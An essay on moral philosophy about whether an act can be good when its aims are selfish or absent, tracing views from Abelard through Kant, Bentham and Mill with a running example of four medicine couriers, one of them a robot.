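# Intention and Outcome in Moral Judgment: Whether an Act Can Be Good When Its Aims Are Selfish or Absent

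## What is being judged when an action is called good

People judge an action morally mostly by its outcome, which is what it brings about, and by the intention behind it, which is what the person was trying to bring about. People who try to help usually do, and then nobody needs to decide whether the intention or the outcome made the action good. But sometimes a good intention leads to a bad outcome, or the reverse, and moral philosophers have argued since at least the twelfth century about how to judge such actions. Some hold that the outcome determines whether an action is right, others that the intention does, and many think that the two are relevant to different questions.

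All of these positions face difficulties when someone does real good while wanting only personal gain, or when something with no aims does real good. The second case has become common now that machines do useful work on their own.

The philosopher G. H. von Wright observed in *Good and Action* that "good" works differently in "a good act" than in "a good knife", because a knife can be excellent as a knife but an act can't be excellent simply as an act. He treated the good act, the good intention or will, and the good man as separate topics. Someone who hears about a large gift to a hospital and says "that was good of him" could be judging any of these, or could just mean that the hospital needed the money.

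### Four couriers

A patient needs a medicine by nightfall. Imagine the same job in the hands of four different couriers.

Ana is delivering medicine to a patient and wants him to get well, but her van breaks down through no fault of hers and the medicine arrives too late to help. In a second case, Ben delivers the medicine on time and the patient recovers, but Ben cares only about his fee. In a third, Cara means to poison the patient but picks up the wrong bottle and cures him. In a fourth, a delivery robot follows its route and brings the medicine on time, and the patient recovers. On some views, the robot has no aims.

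### Outcome, intention, motive and side effect

An action's outcome can mean its actual result, the result the agent could have foreseen, or its expected result, which weights each possible result by its probability. Suppose Ana sets out by van to deliver medicine that always works if it arrives in time. Vans like hers arrive in time 95 times in 100, but hers does not. The expected result of her setting out was very good, since there was a 95 per cent chance of a cure, even though the actual result was no cure.

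An intention is what an agent is trying to bring about, as an end or as a means. Philosophers distinguish three uses of the word (*Intention*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2009): an intention for the future (Ana plans tonight to drive tomorrow), the intention with which someone acts (she loads the van to deliver the medicine), and intentional action (she is driving on purpose). Moral arguments mostly depend on the intention with which someone acts.

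A motive is the consideration or desire that moves the agent to have that intention. Ana and Ben both intend to deliver the medicine on time, but her motive is the patient's health and his is the fee. The utilitarian philosopher John Stuart Mill drew a similar distinction, defining the intention as what the agent "wills to do" and the motive as the feeling that makes him will it.

Intention and motive are less distinct than this suggests. Guver (2024), in *The Unity of Motive*, describes a legal tradition in which a motive is a further intention. The jurist John Salmond, for instance, separated an offender's "immediate intent", which corresponds to the criminal act, from the "ulterior intent" for whose sake he commits it, and held that "ulterior intent" is simply the law's name for motive. This view has some merit, since Ben does intend to collect his fee. Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics*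 (1874), observed that people use "motive" sometimes for the consequence that the agent desires and sometimes for the desire itself. Both usages give the same answer in most of the cases that matter here, because two people who want different consequences are also moved by different desires.

A foreseen side effect is a result the agent expects but doesn't aim at, either as an end or as a means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives the standard example of two bomber pilots. One bombs civilians to break the enemy's resolve, while the other bombs a military target knowing that civilians nearby will die. The number of deaths may be the same, and equally certain, but only the first pilot is trying to kill civilians. According to the doctrine of double effect, causing a harm as a side effect can be permissible where intending the same harm would not be.

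Not everyone accepts this distinction. Sidgwick preferred, for exact moral and legal discussion, to count as intended every consequence that the agent foresees as certain or probable, which would make both pilots intend the deaths. The everyday word "intentionally" also covers more than "intention" does. In one example, a man earns money by pumping water into a house and keeps pumping after he learns that the water is poisoned. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he poisons the household intentionally, even though he neither intends nor desires the harm.

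Most discussion of side effects concerns harms, but the definition also covers benefits. Ben's fee depends on the delivery, so he intends the delivery as a means, but the fee doesn't depend on the patient's recovery. If he expects the recovery but doesn't care about it, it is a side effect of what he was trying to do. The cure in Cara's case isn't a side effect in this sense, because she didn't foresee it.

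### Right, good in its result, creditable

In ordinary praise, people conflate three judgments: that the act was right or at least permissible, that its result was good, and that the agent deserves credit.

Permissibility concerns whether an agent may do something. Vallentyne (2006), in *Consequentialism*, defines a permissible action as one that is not wrong, and distinguishes this from how good anything is. In everyday speech, "right" can mean either "allowed" or "required". In Vallentyne's example, two of an agent's options would each produce 90 units of wellbeing and a third would produce 30. On the view that one must do the most good one can, both of the better options are permissible and neither is obligatory, though the agent must take one of them.

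Moral worth is the credit an agent earns for a right act because of why she did it. Arpaly's *Moral Worth* describes two people who donate the same amount to Oxfam, one out of compassion and the other purely because her accountant urged it. The donors don't deserve the same praise, even though their donations are equally desirable.

People can easily confuse whether someone did what he ought with whether he did it from a good motive. Ross, in *The General Nature of What Is Right*, considers a man who pays a debt solely to avoid a lawsuit, and another who pays to tempt his creditor into reckless speculation with the money. Ross concludes that both men have done their duty, though he grants that it seems natural to say neither has done what he ought. He adds that doing one's duty from certain motives is "morally worthless". Allan Gibbard, in *Shoulds and Shouldn'ts*, gives a starker case, a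 tyrant who spares an innocent man from torture only for the publicity. The tyrant did what morality demanded, but not for the reasons that morality demanded it.

Writers widely agree that the verdicts on act and agent can differ in this way. In *Doubts about Duty as a Secondary Motive*, Isserow (2022) adds that an act with moral worth is not right merely by accident. Most writers accept this too, but they disagree about which motives make an act's rightness more than accidental.

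### Three families of view

Consequentialism is the family of views on which an act's rightness depends only on outcomes. In the classic version, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*, an act is right if and only if no alternative open to the agent would produce a greater balance of good over bad. Consequentialists disagree about what counts as good and about whether rightness depends on actual or expected results.

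In motive-based accounts, the moral quality of an act depends on the motive or will it comes from. A recent example is Michael Slote's *Morals from Motives* (2001). As Liezl van Zyl summarises it in *Rightness and Goodness in Agent-based Virtue Ethics* (2011), an act is right if it comes from a good motive, or at least not from a bad one, and wrong if it comes from a bad one.

Mixed accounts base different verdicts on outcomes, intentions and motives, or combine them in a single verdict. For Ross, an act's motive does not affect whether it is a duty, but it mainly determines the act's moral worth. Broad (1928), in *Analysis of Some Ethical Concepts*, agrees that motive has no bearing on rightness, but he holds that how good an action is depends on both its rightness and its motive. One of two equally right acts can therefore be much better than the other.

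These labels classify theories mainly by how they judge the act, and theories with different labels can agree about who deserves credit. Arpaly calls it a "classroom cliché" that Kant cares about motives and utilitarians only about results. Kant never denied that a shopkeeper who charges fair prices to protect his reputation does the right thing. A utilitarian can consistently say that results alone make giving to charity desirable and that a donor who wants to help deserves more praise than one who wants to lower her taxes.

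### The couriers' verdicts

| Courier | Was the result good? | Was the act permissible? | Does the agent deserve credit? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | No | Yes, on most views | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | Yes, on most views | Little or none |
| Cara | Yes | Disputed | No, and probably blame |
| Robot | Yes | Yes, if the question applies | None, if it has no aims |

No column can be filled in from another. Ana has the only bad result and the best claim to credit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* quotes Kant's view that a good will would still "shine like a jewel" even if it were powerless to carry out its aims. The only serious objection to what Ana did would come from a consequentialist who judges strictly by actual results, and only if Ana had a better option, such as a train that would have got there. Broad calls an act formally right if it fits the situation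 as the agent believes it to be and the agent makes no ethical mistake. The act is materially right if the agent also makes no factual mistake or omission that matters. If there was such a train, Ana's trip was formally right but not materially right.

Cara's is the hard case for permissibility. A consequentialist who counts actual results has to say that she was right to hand over the bottle. Vallentyne accepts that the theory has this kind of implication. In his example, a thief steals a yacht purely to get rich, and the yacht belongs to terrorists who were about to use it to kill thousands. If the theft had the best consequences available, it was permissible. A consequentialist who counts expected results will condemn Cara, since she had every reason to expect the bottle to contain poison, and so will anyone with a motive-based account. On Broad's definitions her act isn't even formally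 right, because in the situation as she saw it she was handing a man poison. This is consistent with his view that motive is irrelevant to rightness, because he can condemn the act for what Cara believed she was doing, whether she wanted the man's money or hated him.

Ben's act passes even Slote's test, provided that wanting a fee is not a bad motive, though it would fail a stricter test that required a good motive. The robot's delivery also passes Slote's test, but only trivially, because the robot has no motives at all. One might reply that a delivery by something without aims is not an act in the relevant sense, and that the question is whether the robot's sender acted permissibly.

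### Selfish aims and empty aims

Ben and the robot pose different problems, although their rows in the table are nearly the same and both produce good results with nothing admirable behind them. Ben's aim is the wrong kind for earning credit because it is self-regarding, meaning that its final object is his own benefit, which could as easily be reputation or a warm feeling as money. On the views that deny the robot any aim, nothing in it counts as trying to achieve the patient's recovery or anything else.

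Arpaly marks the same difference in human cases. Kant's shopkeeper acts for a reason that has nothing to do with morality. She contrasts him with one possible reading of Huckleberry Finn, the boy in Mark Twain's novel who helps a man escape from slavery. If some "purely atavistic mechanism" had moved Huck, like the human soft spot for animals with big eyes, he would not have been acting for reasons at all. Neither the shopkeeper nor Huck, on that reading, would earn praise, but the shopkeeper's reasons can still be examined.

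Ben's case raises questions about how his aim affects the verdict. The answers can come in degrees, since most people's motives are mixed, and Broad gives a way to sort the mixtures. Suppose a courier likes the fee and also cares about the patient, and the considerations against making the trip stay fixed. If exactly one of his two motives would have been enough on its own, Broad calls his motive unmixed, even though the other was present. If either would have been enough, or if both were needed, it is mixed. Ben, as described, is the simple case, because he acts only for the fee. He could therefore be expected to fail if someone offered him more to leave the medicine in a ditch and he had nothing to fear from doing so, since he would have no reason of his own to refuse.

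The first question about the robot is whether it has any aim to assess. Having no aim means more than lacking a reason or motive. People sometimes do things intentionally for no particular reason. Broad also held that someone can act intentionally without a motive if she simply prefers one course as a whole and never compares its features with those of the others. A courier who took the medicine round on a whim would still be trying to deliver the medicine, whereas a robot with no aim would not be trying to do anything.

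Whether a delivery robot lacks an aim depends on what counts as having one. A robot that steers toward a door and corrects its course when something blocks the pavement has an aim in a minimal sense. But that aim would not be selfish like Ben's, because the robot does not benefit from reaching the door.

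## From Abelard to Kant: goodness placed in the will

Peter Abelard, who taught philosophy and theology in and around Paris, argued in his *Ethics* (about 1138) that a person's deeds add nothing to his merit or guilt, because both depend on what he consents to. For Abelard, consenting to something means being fully ready to do it if the chance comes. Someone can want to do a thing without consenting to it, or consent to it and never get the chance to act.

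Two of Abelard's cases separate consent from desire. In one, a master in a rage chases his servant with a sword. The servant runs as long as he can, then kills the master to save himself. He wanted only to stay alive, but he consented to killing, and Abelard counts that consent as a sin. In the other, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peter Abelard* quotes, someone chains a monk to a soft bed between two women. The monk feels pleasure but doesn't consent to it, so he has done nothing wrong. For Abelard, sin is consenting to what one believes one must not do, and he describes it as contempt of God.

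Abelard then describes two men who hang the same criminal, one from zeal for justice and the other from hatred left over from an old feud. Justice demands the hanging, so both do something that ought to happen, but one of them does it well and the other badly. *On Sin*, an excerpt from his *Ethics*, explains how the same deed can be good at one time and bad at another, even though it "does not bear anything good in itself". The sentence "Socrates is seated" is true while Socrates sits and false once he stands up, though only Socrates has changed. In the same way, people who call a deed good are describing the intention behind it.

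Abelard argues that a good deed adds no merit to a good intention, even if the two goods together are worth more than one. Two oxen in one yoke are more useful than a single ox, but they don't earn a reward for it. If someone objects that oxen can't earn anything because they lack reason, he answers that a deed lacks reason too. On this view, the delivery robot's work, like that of the oxen, has value but no merit.

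His best-known argument concerns two men who each have the money and the intention to build houses for the poor. One builds them, but thieves rob the other before he can start. Abelard reasons that if the building itself added to the first man's merit, money could make people better, and "the richer men were the better they could become". He calls this "the height of insanity". On this view, Ana loses no merit when her van breaks down, and Cara gains none from the cure, since she had consented to a poisoning.

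Abelard's argument is strong, but it depends on the robbed man having done everything in his power. Plenty of people say they would build houses for the poor if they had the money, but many of them have only a wish. Most people also admire the man who built the houses more than the man who couldn't, though Abelard can reply that they are admiring the houses rather than the man. Adam Smith later examined this habit in his discussion of fortune.

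### Sincere mistakes

If guilt requires going against one's conscience, a sincere persecutor seems to be innocent. Abelard accepted this even for the men who crucified Christ. In his view, if they sincerely believed that God wanted it, and had not reached that belief through negligence, they showed God no contempt and did not sin. They would have sinned by sparing Christ against their conscience. The Council of Sens condemned this teaching, along with others of Abelard's, in about 1140.

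Abelard didn't think sincerity made the persecutors' intention good. For an intention to be good, he thought, a person must believe that he is acting well and pleasing God, and be right. He disagreed with people who thought the belief was enough. So a sincere persecutor isn't guilty, but his act isn't good either. Abelard planned a second book of the *Ethics* on doing well but gave it up after a page, so his account of sin is much fuller than his account of goodness.

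The requirement of truth also brings back some of the luck Abelard had tried to exclude. A sincere man's intention can apparently fail to be good because he had bad teachers, even though a man loses no merit by being robbed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Abelard thought conscience could be guided by the Golden Rule, which anyone can discover by reason alone. That narrows the problem but doesn't remove it, since a persecutor might sincerely say he would want others to correct him by force if he ever fell into heresy.

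Another difficulty is that only God can see intentions. Abelard's solution was to let human courts work by a different standard. In one of his examples, a poor mother takes her baby into her rags to keep it warm and smothers it by accident. He thinks she isn't at fault, but that the bishop should still give her a heavy penance so that other mothers will take more care. A judge who knows that the witnesses against an innocent man are lying, but can't legally prove it, has to convict him. Courts also punish arson more severely than fornication because fires do more damage to the public, although Abelard thought fornication worse in God's eyes. He therefore thinks outcomes matter a great deal in deciding whom to punish, even though they don't affect who deserves it.

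### Rescue without merit

Abelard assumed that people sometimes act from love of God or of their neighbour. Bernard Mandeville, a Dutch physician living in London, thought they did this far less often than they supposed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Mandeville*, in 1714 he republished his poem *The Grumbling Hive* in a larger book subtitled *Private Vices, Publick Benefits*, and added an essay on the origin of moral virtue.

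In *The Fable of the Bees*, Mandeville calls a person virtuous only if he goes against natural impulse and tries to benefit others or master his own passions "out of a Rational Ambition of being good". By this standard, he says, someone who saves a baby about to fall into a fire deserves no credit. Although the baby benefited, the rescuer "only obliged" himself, because watching it fall would have caused him pain and he acted to spare himself that pain.

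Mandeville describes the rescue as neither good nor bad, although the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Mandeville* summarises him as holding that many supposedly virtuous acts were self-interested at their core "and therefore vicious". He thought pity the gentlest of the passions but distrusted it because it is guided by neither reason nor the public interest, and he points out that it has led judges to give corrupt verdicts.

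His other argument is about results. In the poem, a hive of greedy, vain and dishonest bees grows rich, because luxury and vanity give the poor work. Then Jove makes all the bees honest. Lawyers, jailers and the smiths who made locks and bars lose their work. Weavers and builders lose theirs too, because fashions stop changing. The shrunken hive, now virtuous and poor, finally moves into a hollow tree.

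In his 1723 essay on charity schools, Mandeville wrote that "Pride and Vanity have built more Hospitals than all the Virtues together." He describes a rich physician, whom readers usually identify as John Radcliffe, who left very little to relatives in need and a fortune to a university that didn't need it, though the university could still use the money.

Ben, the courier, illustrates Mandeville's point about selfishness. He does the patient as much good as a saint would have done, but for a fee. Mandeville claimed only that private vices could become public benefits under the "dextrous Management of a skilful Politician", and Ben's case shows why the management matters. He is useful because someone arranged to pay him only if the medicine arrives. Mandeville's claim about results could be true even if he were wrong about the rescuer's motives, and vice versa.

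### Butler's stone

Joseph Butler, an Anglican clergyman and later a bishop, replied to theories of universal selfishness in his *Fifteen Sermons* (1726). The preface names Hobbes and La Rochefoucauld but not Mandeville, though the argument of the eleventh sermon applies to him too.

Butler separates self-love, a person's general desire for his own happiness, from particular appetites and affections such as hunger, ambition, revenge and love of a friend. These appetites and affections aim at things other than pleasure. Hunger is a desire for food, and eating is pleasant because the hungry person wanted food. If people desired only pleasure, they would enjoy eating a meal no more than swallowing a stone. The same goes for helping. Someone who is delighted when a patient recovers must already have wanted the patient to recover, or the news would not have pleased her.

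He adds that an affection isn't selfish just because it is one's own. Every desire that moves a person is that person's desire, including love of a neighbour, but whether it is selfish depends on what it is a desire for. People also regularly act against their own interest. A man who rushes into certain ruin to satisfy a passing desire isn't acting from self-love, but a man who labours for a large reward without knowing what it will be is.

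Butler's point also applies to Mandeville's rescuer, who is avoiding pain rather than seeking pleasure. The sight of a baby falling into a fire is painful because we don't want the baby to burn. Mandeville could reply that the pain might be a brute reaction, like wincing at a screech, with no concern for the baby in it, or that the rescuer wants the baby to be safe only as a means to his own comfort. Butler's argument doesn't rule out either possibility. To find out whether either is true of a particular rescuer, we would have to ask what he would do if he had an easier way to end his distress. Someone who wanted only his own comfort would be just as happy to shut his eyes, if that worked as well as saving the baby.

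Some people probably would shut their eyes. Butler shows that enjoying helping is no evidence that someone helped for the enjoyment, which is a weaker claim than that helpers are unselfish, but still an important one. A courier who makes deliveries to feel happy, and would gladly take a pill instead, has a self-regarding aim, unlike one who is happy because the patient is well.

### Hume on the motive that comes first

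David Hume agreed with Abelard that a deed has no merit of its own, but he argued for this without theology. When we praise an action, he wrote in the third book of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), we treat it as a sign of the motive that produced it. We blame someone for failing to do something because we assume he lacked the proper motive, and we withdraw the blame if we learn that he had the motive but circumstances stopped him, as they stopped Abelard's robbed founder.

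Hume then argues that the motive that first makes an action virtuous can't be the wish to do what is virtuous. Suppose a father looks after his child only because doing so is virtuous. The action must already be virtuous, or he would have nothing to respond to. But on Hume's account an action gets its virtue from the motive behind it, so if that motive is again the thought that the action is virtuous, the explanation is circular. Some other motive must have made this kind of action virtuous in the first place. In the father's case it is natural affection, and we blame a father who neglects his child because the neglect shows that he lacks it.

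Hume allows that people sometimes act from a sense of duty alone. A man who finds that he feels no gratitude may hate himself for it and do what a grateful person would do, either to acquire the feeling by practice or to hide from himself that he lacks it. Hume regards this as a substitute for acting from gratitude, and thinks it makes sense only because other people do feel grateful.

Hume needed the argument for a puzzle about justice. He asks why he should repay a loan that is due. Self-interest doesn't always favour repayment. Concern for the public is too remote to move most people, and the loan may be secret anyway. Kindness to the lender may not give him a reason either, since the lender might be a miser or an enemy. There seems to be no natural motive for honesty that covers every debt, and Hume concludes that justice depends on human conventions. People set up rules about property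 and promises because everyone does better under them, and only later come to approve of keeping the rules.

The argument's weak point is that the circle arises only if an action gets its rightness, or whatever the dutiful person responds to, from her motive. If something else makes repaying a debt right, she can repay it because it is right, without circular reasoning. Immanuel Kant avoided the circle in this way, though he wasn't responding to this passage.

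### Kant's good will

Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) opens by claiming that nothing is good without limitation except a good will. Intelligence, courage, wealth and health can be good or bad depending on who has them, and a cool head makes a scoundrel both more dangerous and more repellent. A good will, by contrast, is good even if it achieves nothing. Kant adds that a person with a good will uses every means in her power rather than merely wishing. If she does this and still fails, her will is no less good, and the same condition applies to Abelard's robbed founder.

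The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Kant's good will as a commitment to doing what morality requires, whatever else one wants, though in English the phrase misleadingly suggests a kind heart. Human beings often want other things, so for them this commitment takes the form of acting from duty.

Kant distinguishes between acting from duty and merely acting in conformity with it. In one of his examples, a shopkeeper charges everyone the same price, so that a child can buy from him as safely as an adult. His customers are served honestly, but Kant says this doesn't entitle us to believe that he acts from principles of honesty, because his business also requires honest service. Nor can we assume that he treats his customers equally out of affection for them. Kant concludes that he acts from self-interest.

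The shopkeeper did what duty requires, and his action lacks only moral worth. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant says that an action has "legality" if it conforms to the law, whatever its incentive, and "morality" if the thought of duty is also its incentive. The shopkeeper's action and Ben's delivery both have legality.

Satne (2013), in *Reliability of motivation and the moral value of actions*, reports that some of Kant's interpreters give actions in conformity with duty the same moral worth as actions from duty, while others deny that the former are even permissible. The second view sounds bizarre, but Kant's test of maxims can lead to it. A maxim is the principle that links an agent's circumstances to what she does, and Kant tests it by asking whether she could will it as a law for everyone. If the shopkeeper's maxim is "do whatever pays", it would also permit him to cheat the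 child when cheating paid, but if it is "charge everyone the same, since this keeps customers", it seems harmless.

Satne concludes that actions in conformity with duty are often permissible, and that Kant had separate criteria for rightness and moral worth. This reading fits Kant's text better than either alternative. Kant says the shopkeeper's conduct conforms to duty, and the example would lose its point if that conduct were wrong.

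### The philanthropist before and after his grief

The shopkeeper is an easy case for Kant because nobody thinks that looking after one's business is admirable. He says it is harder to judge cases in which a person enjoys doing what duty requires. Most people take good care of their lives because they like being alive. Kant finds moral worth in self-preservation only when it is done from duty, as when a man whom misfortune has left longing for death keeps himself alive because he thinks he must.

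Kant's next example, which has caused the most trouble, is of people so sympathetic that they enjoy spreading happiness, with no thought of vanity or gain. Kant says that their helpful actions, however amiable, have no true moral worth. In the translation that Satne uses, such an action "deserves praise and encouragement but not esteem". He treats sympathy like the desire for honour, which sometimes happens to lead to what is useful and right.

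Kant next imagines that grief has extinguished this man's sympathy for others. The man can still help people in need, but he is too occupied with his own troubles to be moved by theirs. He rouses himself and helps them anyway, without any inclination, because it is his duty. Kant says that only now does the man's action have genuine moral worth. He adds a third man, who is cold by temperament and indifferent to the sufferings of others, and says that this man could still find in himself a source of far higher worth than a good-natured temperament could give him.

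This is close to Hume's example of the man without gratitude, but the two philosophers draw opposite lessons from it. Hume sees someone making up for the lack of a good motive, while Kant thinks the best motive has only now become visible. Kant avoids Hume's circle because his argument that helping is a duty doesn't depend on anyone already being moved to help. Later in the *Groundwork* he describes a prosperous man who sees others struggling and decides that it is no concern of his. Kant argues that the man couldn't will that everyone live by this principle, because he will sometimes need help himself and would have robbed himself of any hope of it.

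### Whether Kant slights kindness

Readers have objected to Kant's example of the philanthropist almost from the start. Friedrich Schiller joked in verse about a man who worries that he isn't virtuous because he enjoys helping his friends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides the objection into two parts. First, we don't usually think better of help given from duty than of help given from concern, least of all among family and friends. Second, Kant seems to require that no other motive cooperate with duty, so any fondness for the person one helps would deprive the action of moral worth.

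The second part of the complaint, that sympathy spoils a good action, is easier to answer. Kant removes the man's sympathy to isolate duty because, as he says just before these examples, duty is hard to tell apart from inclination when both favor the same action. It doesn't follow that an action loses its worth when both are present. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* he even makes it a duty to cultivate sympathy, and tells people not to avoid sickrooms and debtors' prisons in order to escape painful feelings.

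The first part needs an account of what the sympathetic man's action lacks. Kant says the action agrees with duty only by accident. This could mean that sympathy is unreliable, since it comes and goes, and a tired or grieving person may not have any. Satne sets out in detail an obvious reply to this reading. A sense of duty also varies in strength from person to person, and someone with a warm heart and a weak conscience may help more dependably out of warmth. If reliability were what mattered, Kant's claim that only duty makes the agreement more than accidental would be empirical and quite possibly false.

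Satne argues that the reliability reading also gets Kant's psychology wrong. On that reading, motives are forces that push a person with more or less strength, whereas Kant held that a desire moves someone to act only when she adopts it into her maxim as a reason. Moral judgment therefore applies to the principle she has adopted. The sympathetic man's principle is to help when he feels moved to. That principle doesn't refer to whether the help is right, so even when it is right, he doesn't give it for that reason.

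Suppose a courier is delivering medicine out of pity for the patient, and on the way she meets a weeping stranger who is less ill but begs her for it. If pity is her only motive, she may well give it to him. A courier who also cared whether it was right to give it away would have a reason to drive on. This is the main point of Barbara Herman's reading of Kant's philanthropist, and Mandeville had earlier made a similar point with his example of judges corrupted by pity. He wrote, much as Kant might have, that someone who acts from pity has only "indulged a Passion that has happened to be beneficial to the Publick".

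Mandeville and Kant disagree about sympathy and about the role of struggle in virtue. Mandeville thinks that pity is really self-relief and that virtue consists in overcoming one's nature. Kant says that the sympathetic man isn't vain or self-interested, and nothing in his view makes the struggle itself the source of worth. For Kant, an agent with no contrary desires, such as God, would have a good will without any sense of constraint.

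These readings remove most of the harshness from Kant's view, but probably not all of it. Kant still ranks sympathy with the desire for honour, and Butler's argument gives a reason to disagree, since someone who wants honour wants something for himself, while the sympathetic man wants another person to be well. Kant blurs this difference by saying that sympathetic people delight in the happiness of others "so far as it is their own work", which makes the philanthropist sound a little as if he helps for the sake of good feelings. Without that clause, he helps people because they are in need, and their need is a large part of why he ought to help them. Herman, Richard Henson and their critics would later argue about whether he must also have duty in mind.

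### Knowing one's own motives

The philanthropist is a clear example because Kant tells us his motives. In the second part of the *Groundwork* (4:407), Kant admits that we never have this information about real people. Experience can't establish with certainty a single case in which someone acted from duty alone. Even if a person examines himself closely and finds nothing except duty that could have moved him to a great sacrifice, a hidden impulse of self-love may have been the real cause. People also like to credit themselves with nobler motives than they have. Kant says that anyone who looks closely at human plans keeps running into "the dear self".

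Abelard worried about reading other people's intentions, and Kant extends the doubt to our own. The doubt affects good conduct more than bad. If the shopkeeper overcharges a child when nobody is watching, we learn that honesty was not his principle, but if he charges the fair price, we learn much less, since he may have expected someone to find out. Satne makes a similar point about the two philanthropists, whose outward conduct may hardly differ. If Ben refused a bribe to leave the medicine in a ditch, that would be evidence that he doesn't care only about money. It wouldn't show that he cares about duty, because he might be proud of his delivery record. Several such tests could still justify considerable confidence, and Kant denies only that they could provide certainty.

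He didn't think this doubt weakened anyone's obligations, because what people ought to do doesn't depend on whether anyone has ever done it from the right motive. In his example, everyone owes their friends complete sincerity, even if there has never been a sincere friend.

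## The utilitarians, 1789 to 1907: acts judged by results, agents by motives

Kant made an action's moral worth depend on a motive that nobody can observe with certainty. His English contemporary Jeremy Bentham, a legal reformer, was a utilitarian, meaning that he judged actions, laws and everything else by how much happiness they produce. He still needed an account of intention and motive, because he thought the harm an action tends to do depends partly on what the agent had in mind.

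Bentham's *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) distinguishes two ways of intending a consequence. An agent directly intends a consequence if the prospect of producing it helps move him to act. He obliquely intends it if he sees that it is likely but the prospect plays no part in moving him.

Bentham's example is the death of King William II, whom Sir Walter Tyrrel shot with an arrow during a stag hunt. If Tyrrel was aiming at a stag, saw that he was as likely to kill the king, and shot anyway, he killed the king with oblique intention. If he wanted to rob the body, he intended the death directly, but only as a means. If he shot from hatred and wanted nothing more, the death was his ultimate end. An obliquely intended result is a foreseen side effect, which the doctrine of double effect treats differently from a result intended as a means or an end.

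Bentham thought that people who praise a "good intention" seldom know what they mean. Strictly speaking, only pleasure and freedom from pain are good in themselves, and anything else is good because of its effects. So an intention can be good because of its consequences or, more loosely, because of the motive behind it. He adds that the consequences depend on circumstances, which an agent may or may not know about but doesn't intend. Cara, for example, intends to hand over the bottle but is mistaken about what is in it.

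### Why no motive is bad in itself

Bentham had two arguments that no kind of motive is bad in itself. The first, in his chapter *Of Motives*, is that every motive is at bottom the prospect of gaining pleasure or avoiding pain, and both are good. He applied this even to malice. The pleasure a cruel man takes in his enemy's suffering is "wretched", but until it leads to something bad, it is as good as any other pleasure that is no more intense.

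Butler's point about the stone counts against this argument. A cruel man enjoys his enemy's pain because he already wanted the enemy to suffer, and he acts from that desire, whatever pleasure comes later. Someone can agree that all pleasure is good and still think it bad to want another person to suffer. In *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick found that deliberate malevolence was the only motive people commonly condemn as bad in itself, though they make an exception for righteous indignation.

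The second argument doesn't depend on Bentham's psychology. Bentham went through the motives one by one and gave examples of good and bad acts that each can lead to. A man who wants money might murder his neighbour's enemy or plough his neighbour's field. A boy might read an improving book, spin a top or let a mad ox loose in a crowd, all out of curiosity. People overlook this because they change the motive's name to suit the act, so that the desire for money becomes "lucre" in the murderer and "industry" in the ploughman. Avarice is always a bad motive, but only because people use the word for the desire for money when they already disapprove of what it has led to.

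Bentham classified motives by how closely they bring a person's interests into line with other people's. Goodwill is social, ill will is dissocial, and the desires for money, power and physical pleasure are self-regarding. He called the love of reputation "semi-social" because people want a good name for themselves but usually have to be useful to others to get it.

### The baker's disposition

Bentham denied that motives are good or bad in themselves, and instead judged people by their disposition, meaning their lasting tendency to do things they expect to help or harm others. We infer someone's disposition from what the person does and why. This inference assumes that results usually match intentions and that someone who means harm once is apt to mean it again.

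Several of Bentham's examples are about bakers. One sells a loaf to a hungry man at the usual price, which gives no reason to think him better or worse than his neighbours. A second gives a loaf away out of compassion, which indicates a good disposition. A third hands out free bread during a shortage because he wants his neighbours to think well of him. Bentham says his disposition is good too, even if nobody knows whether he feels anything for the poor. The third baker may be generous only when people are watching, but he could still be generous often in a small town, where people could be watching most of the time.

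Ben, the courier who cares only about his fee, is like the first baker, so Bentham would neither praise nor blame him. He would judge Cara's disposition bad, even though her patient recovered, because his inference starts from what she expected to happen. Abelard would also condemn her, but for him her guilt consists in consenting to a poisoning, while Bentham treats what she did as evidence of what she is likely to do on other occasions. Bentham's account seems to leave something out, since most people would blame her for this attempt even if they were sure she had never tried such a thing before and never would again.

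### The rescuer and the tyrant

Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1861), separated the judgment of the act from the judgment of the agent more sharply. He held that someone who saves a drowning man does what is right, whether he acts from duty or hopes to be paid, and that someone who betrays a friend's trust commits a crime, even if he does it to serve another friend to whom he owes more. Mill was answering critics who said that utilitarians expect too much of people by requiring them always to act for the good of society. He replied that utilitarianism defines people's duties but doesn't require them to act from duty. By his estimate, people do ninety-nine hundredths of what they do from other motives, and rightly so.

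The Rev. J. Llewellyn Davies, a critic whose fairness Mill praised, objected with a different example of a rescue. A tyrant's enemy jumps into the sea to escape him, and the tyrant saves the man from drowning only to inflict worse tortures on him. Davies asked whether it would make anything clearer to call this rescue "a morally right action".

Mill answered in a footnote to the second edition (1864), but dropped the footnote from later editions. He thought Davies had confused motive with intention. The tyrant and a kind rescuer perform different acts, because the tyrant's rescue is only the first step in an act far worse than leaving the man to drown. "The morality of the action depends entirely upon the intention", Mill wrote. A motive that doesn't change the act doesn't change its morality, but it greatly affects our opinion of the agent, especially if it indicates a habit of mind likely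 to lead to more good or harm.

This deals with the tyrant, but the paid rescuer also has a further aim, collecting a reward, so his rescue is the first step in something longer too. Mill can accept this, since collecting a reward is harmless and torture isn't. But then Davies was right that an agent's reason for rescuing someone can make the rescue wrong, and Mill differs only in calling that kind of reason an intention.

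Mill didn't keep to his own distinction either. In his example of a man who betrays one friend to serve another, he calls serving the other friend the man's "object". The man is trying to bring this about, so by the footnote's definition it seems to be part of his intention, but Mill had offered it as an example of a motive that doesn't affect the verdict. He could say that the further aim does change the act, though not by enough to excuse it. Mill doesn't discuss this in the footnote, or Davies's second case, in which a man breaks a friend's trust because keeping it would fatally injure that same friend.

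Suppose the tyrant pulls his enemy out of the water but dies of a stroke before he can torture him, and the man goes home. Mill would have to say that the rescue was wrong, because of what the tyrant meant to do next. A utilitarian who finds that strange can count the rescue and the torture as two acts. The rescue was right, the torture would have been wrong, and the tyrant's best option was to rescue the man and let him go. This account is simpler, and the tyrant's intention still matters in it. Drowning might be a better death than the one the tyrant planned, so a bystander would need to know the plan before deciding whether to help with the rescue.

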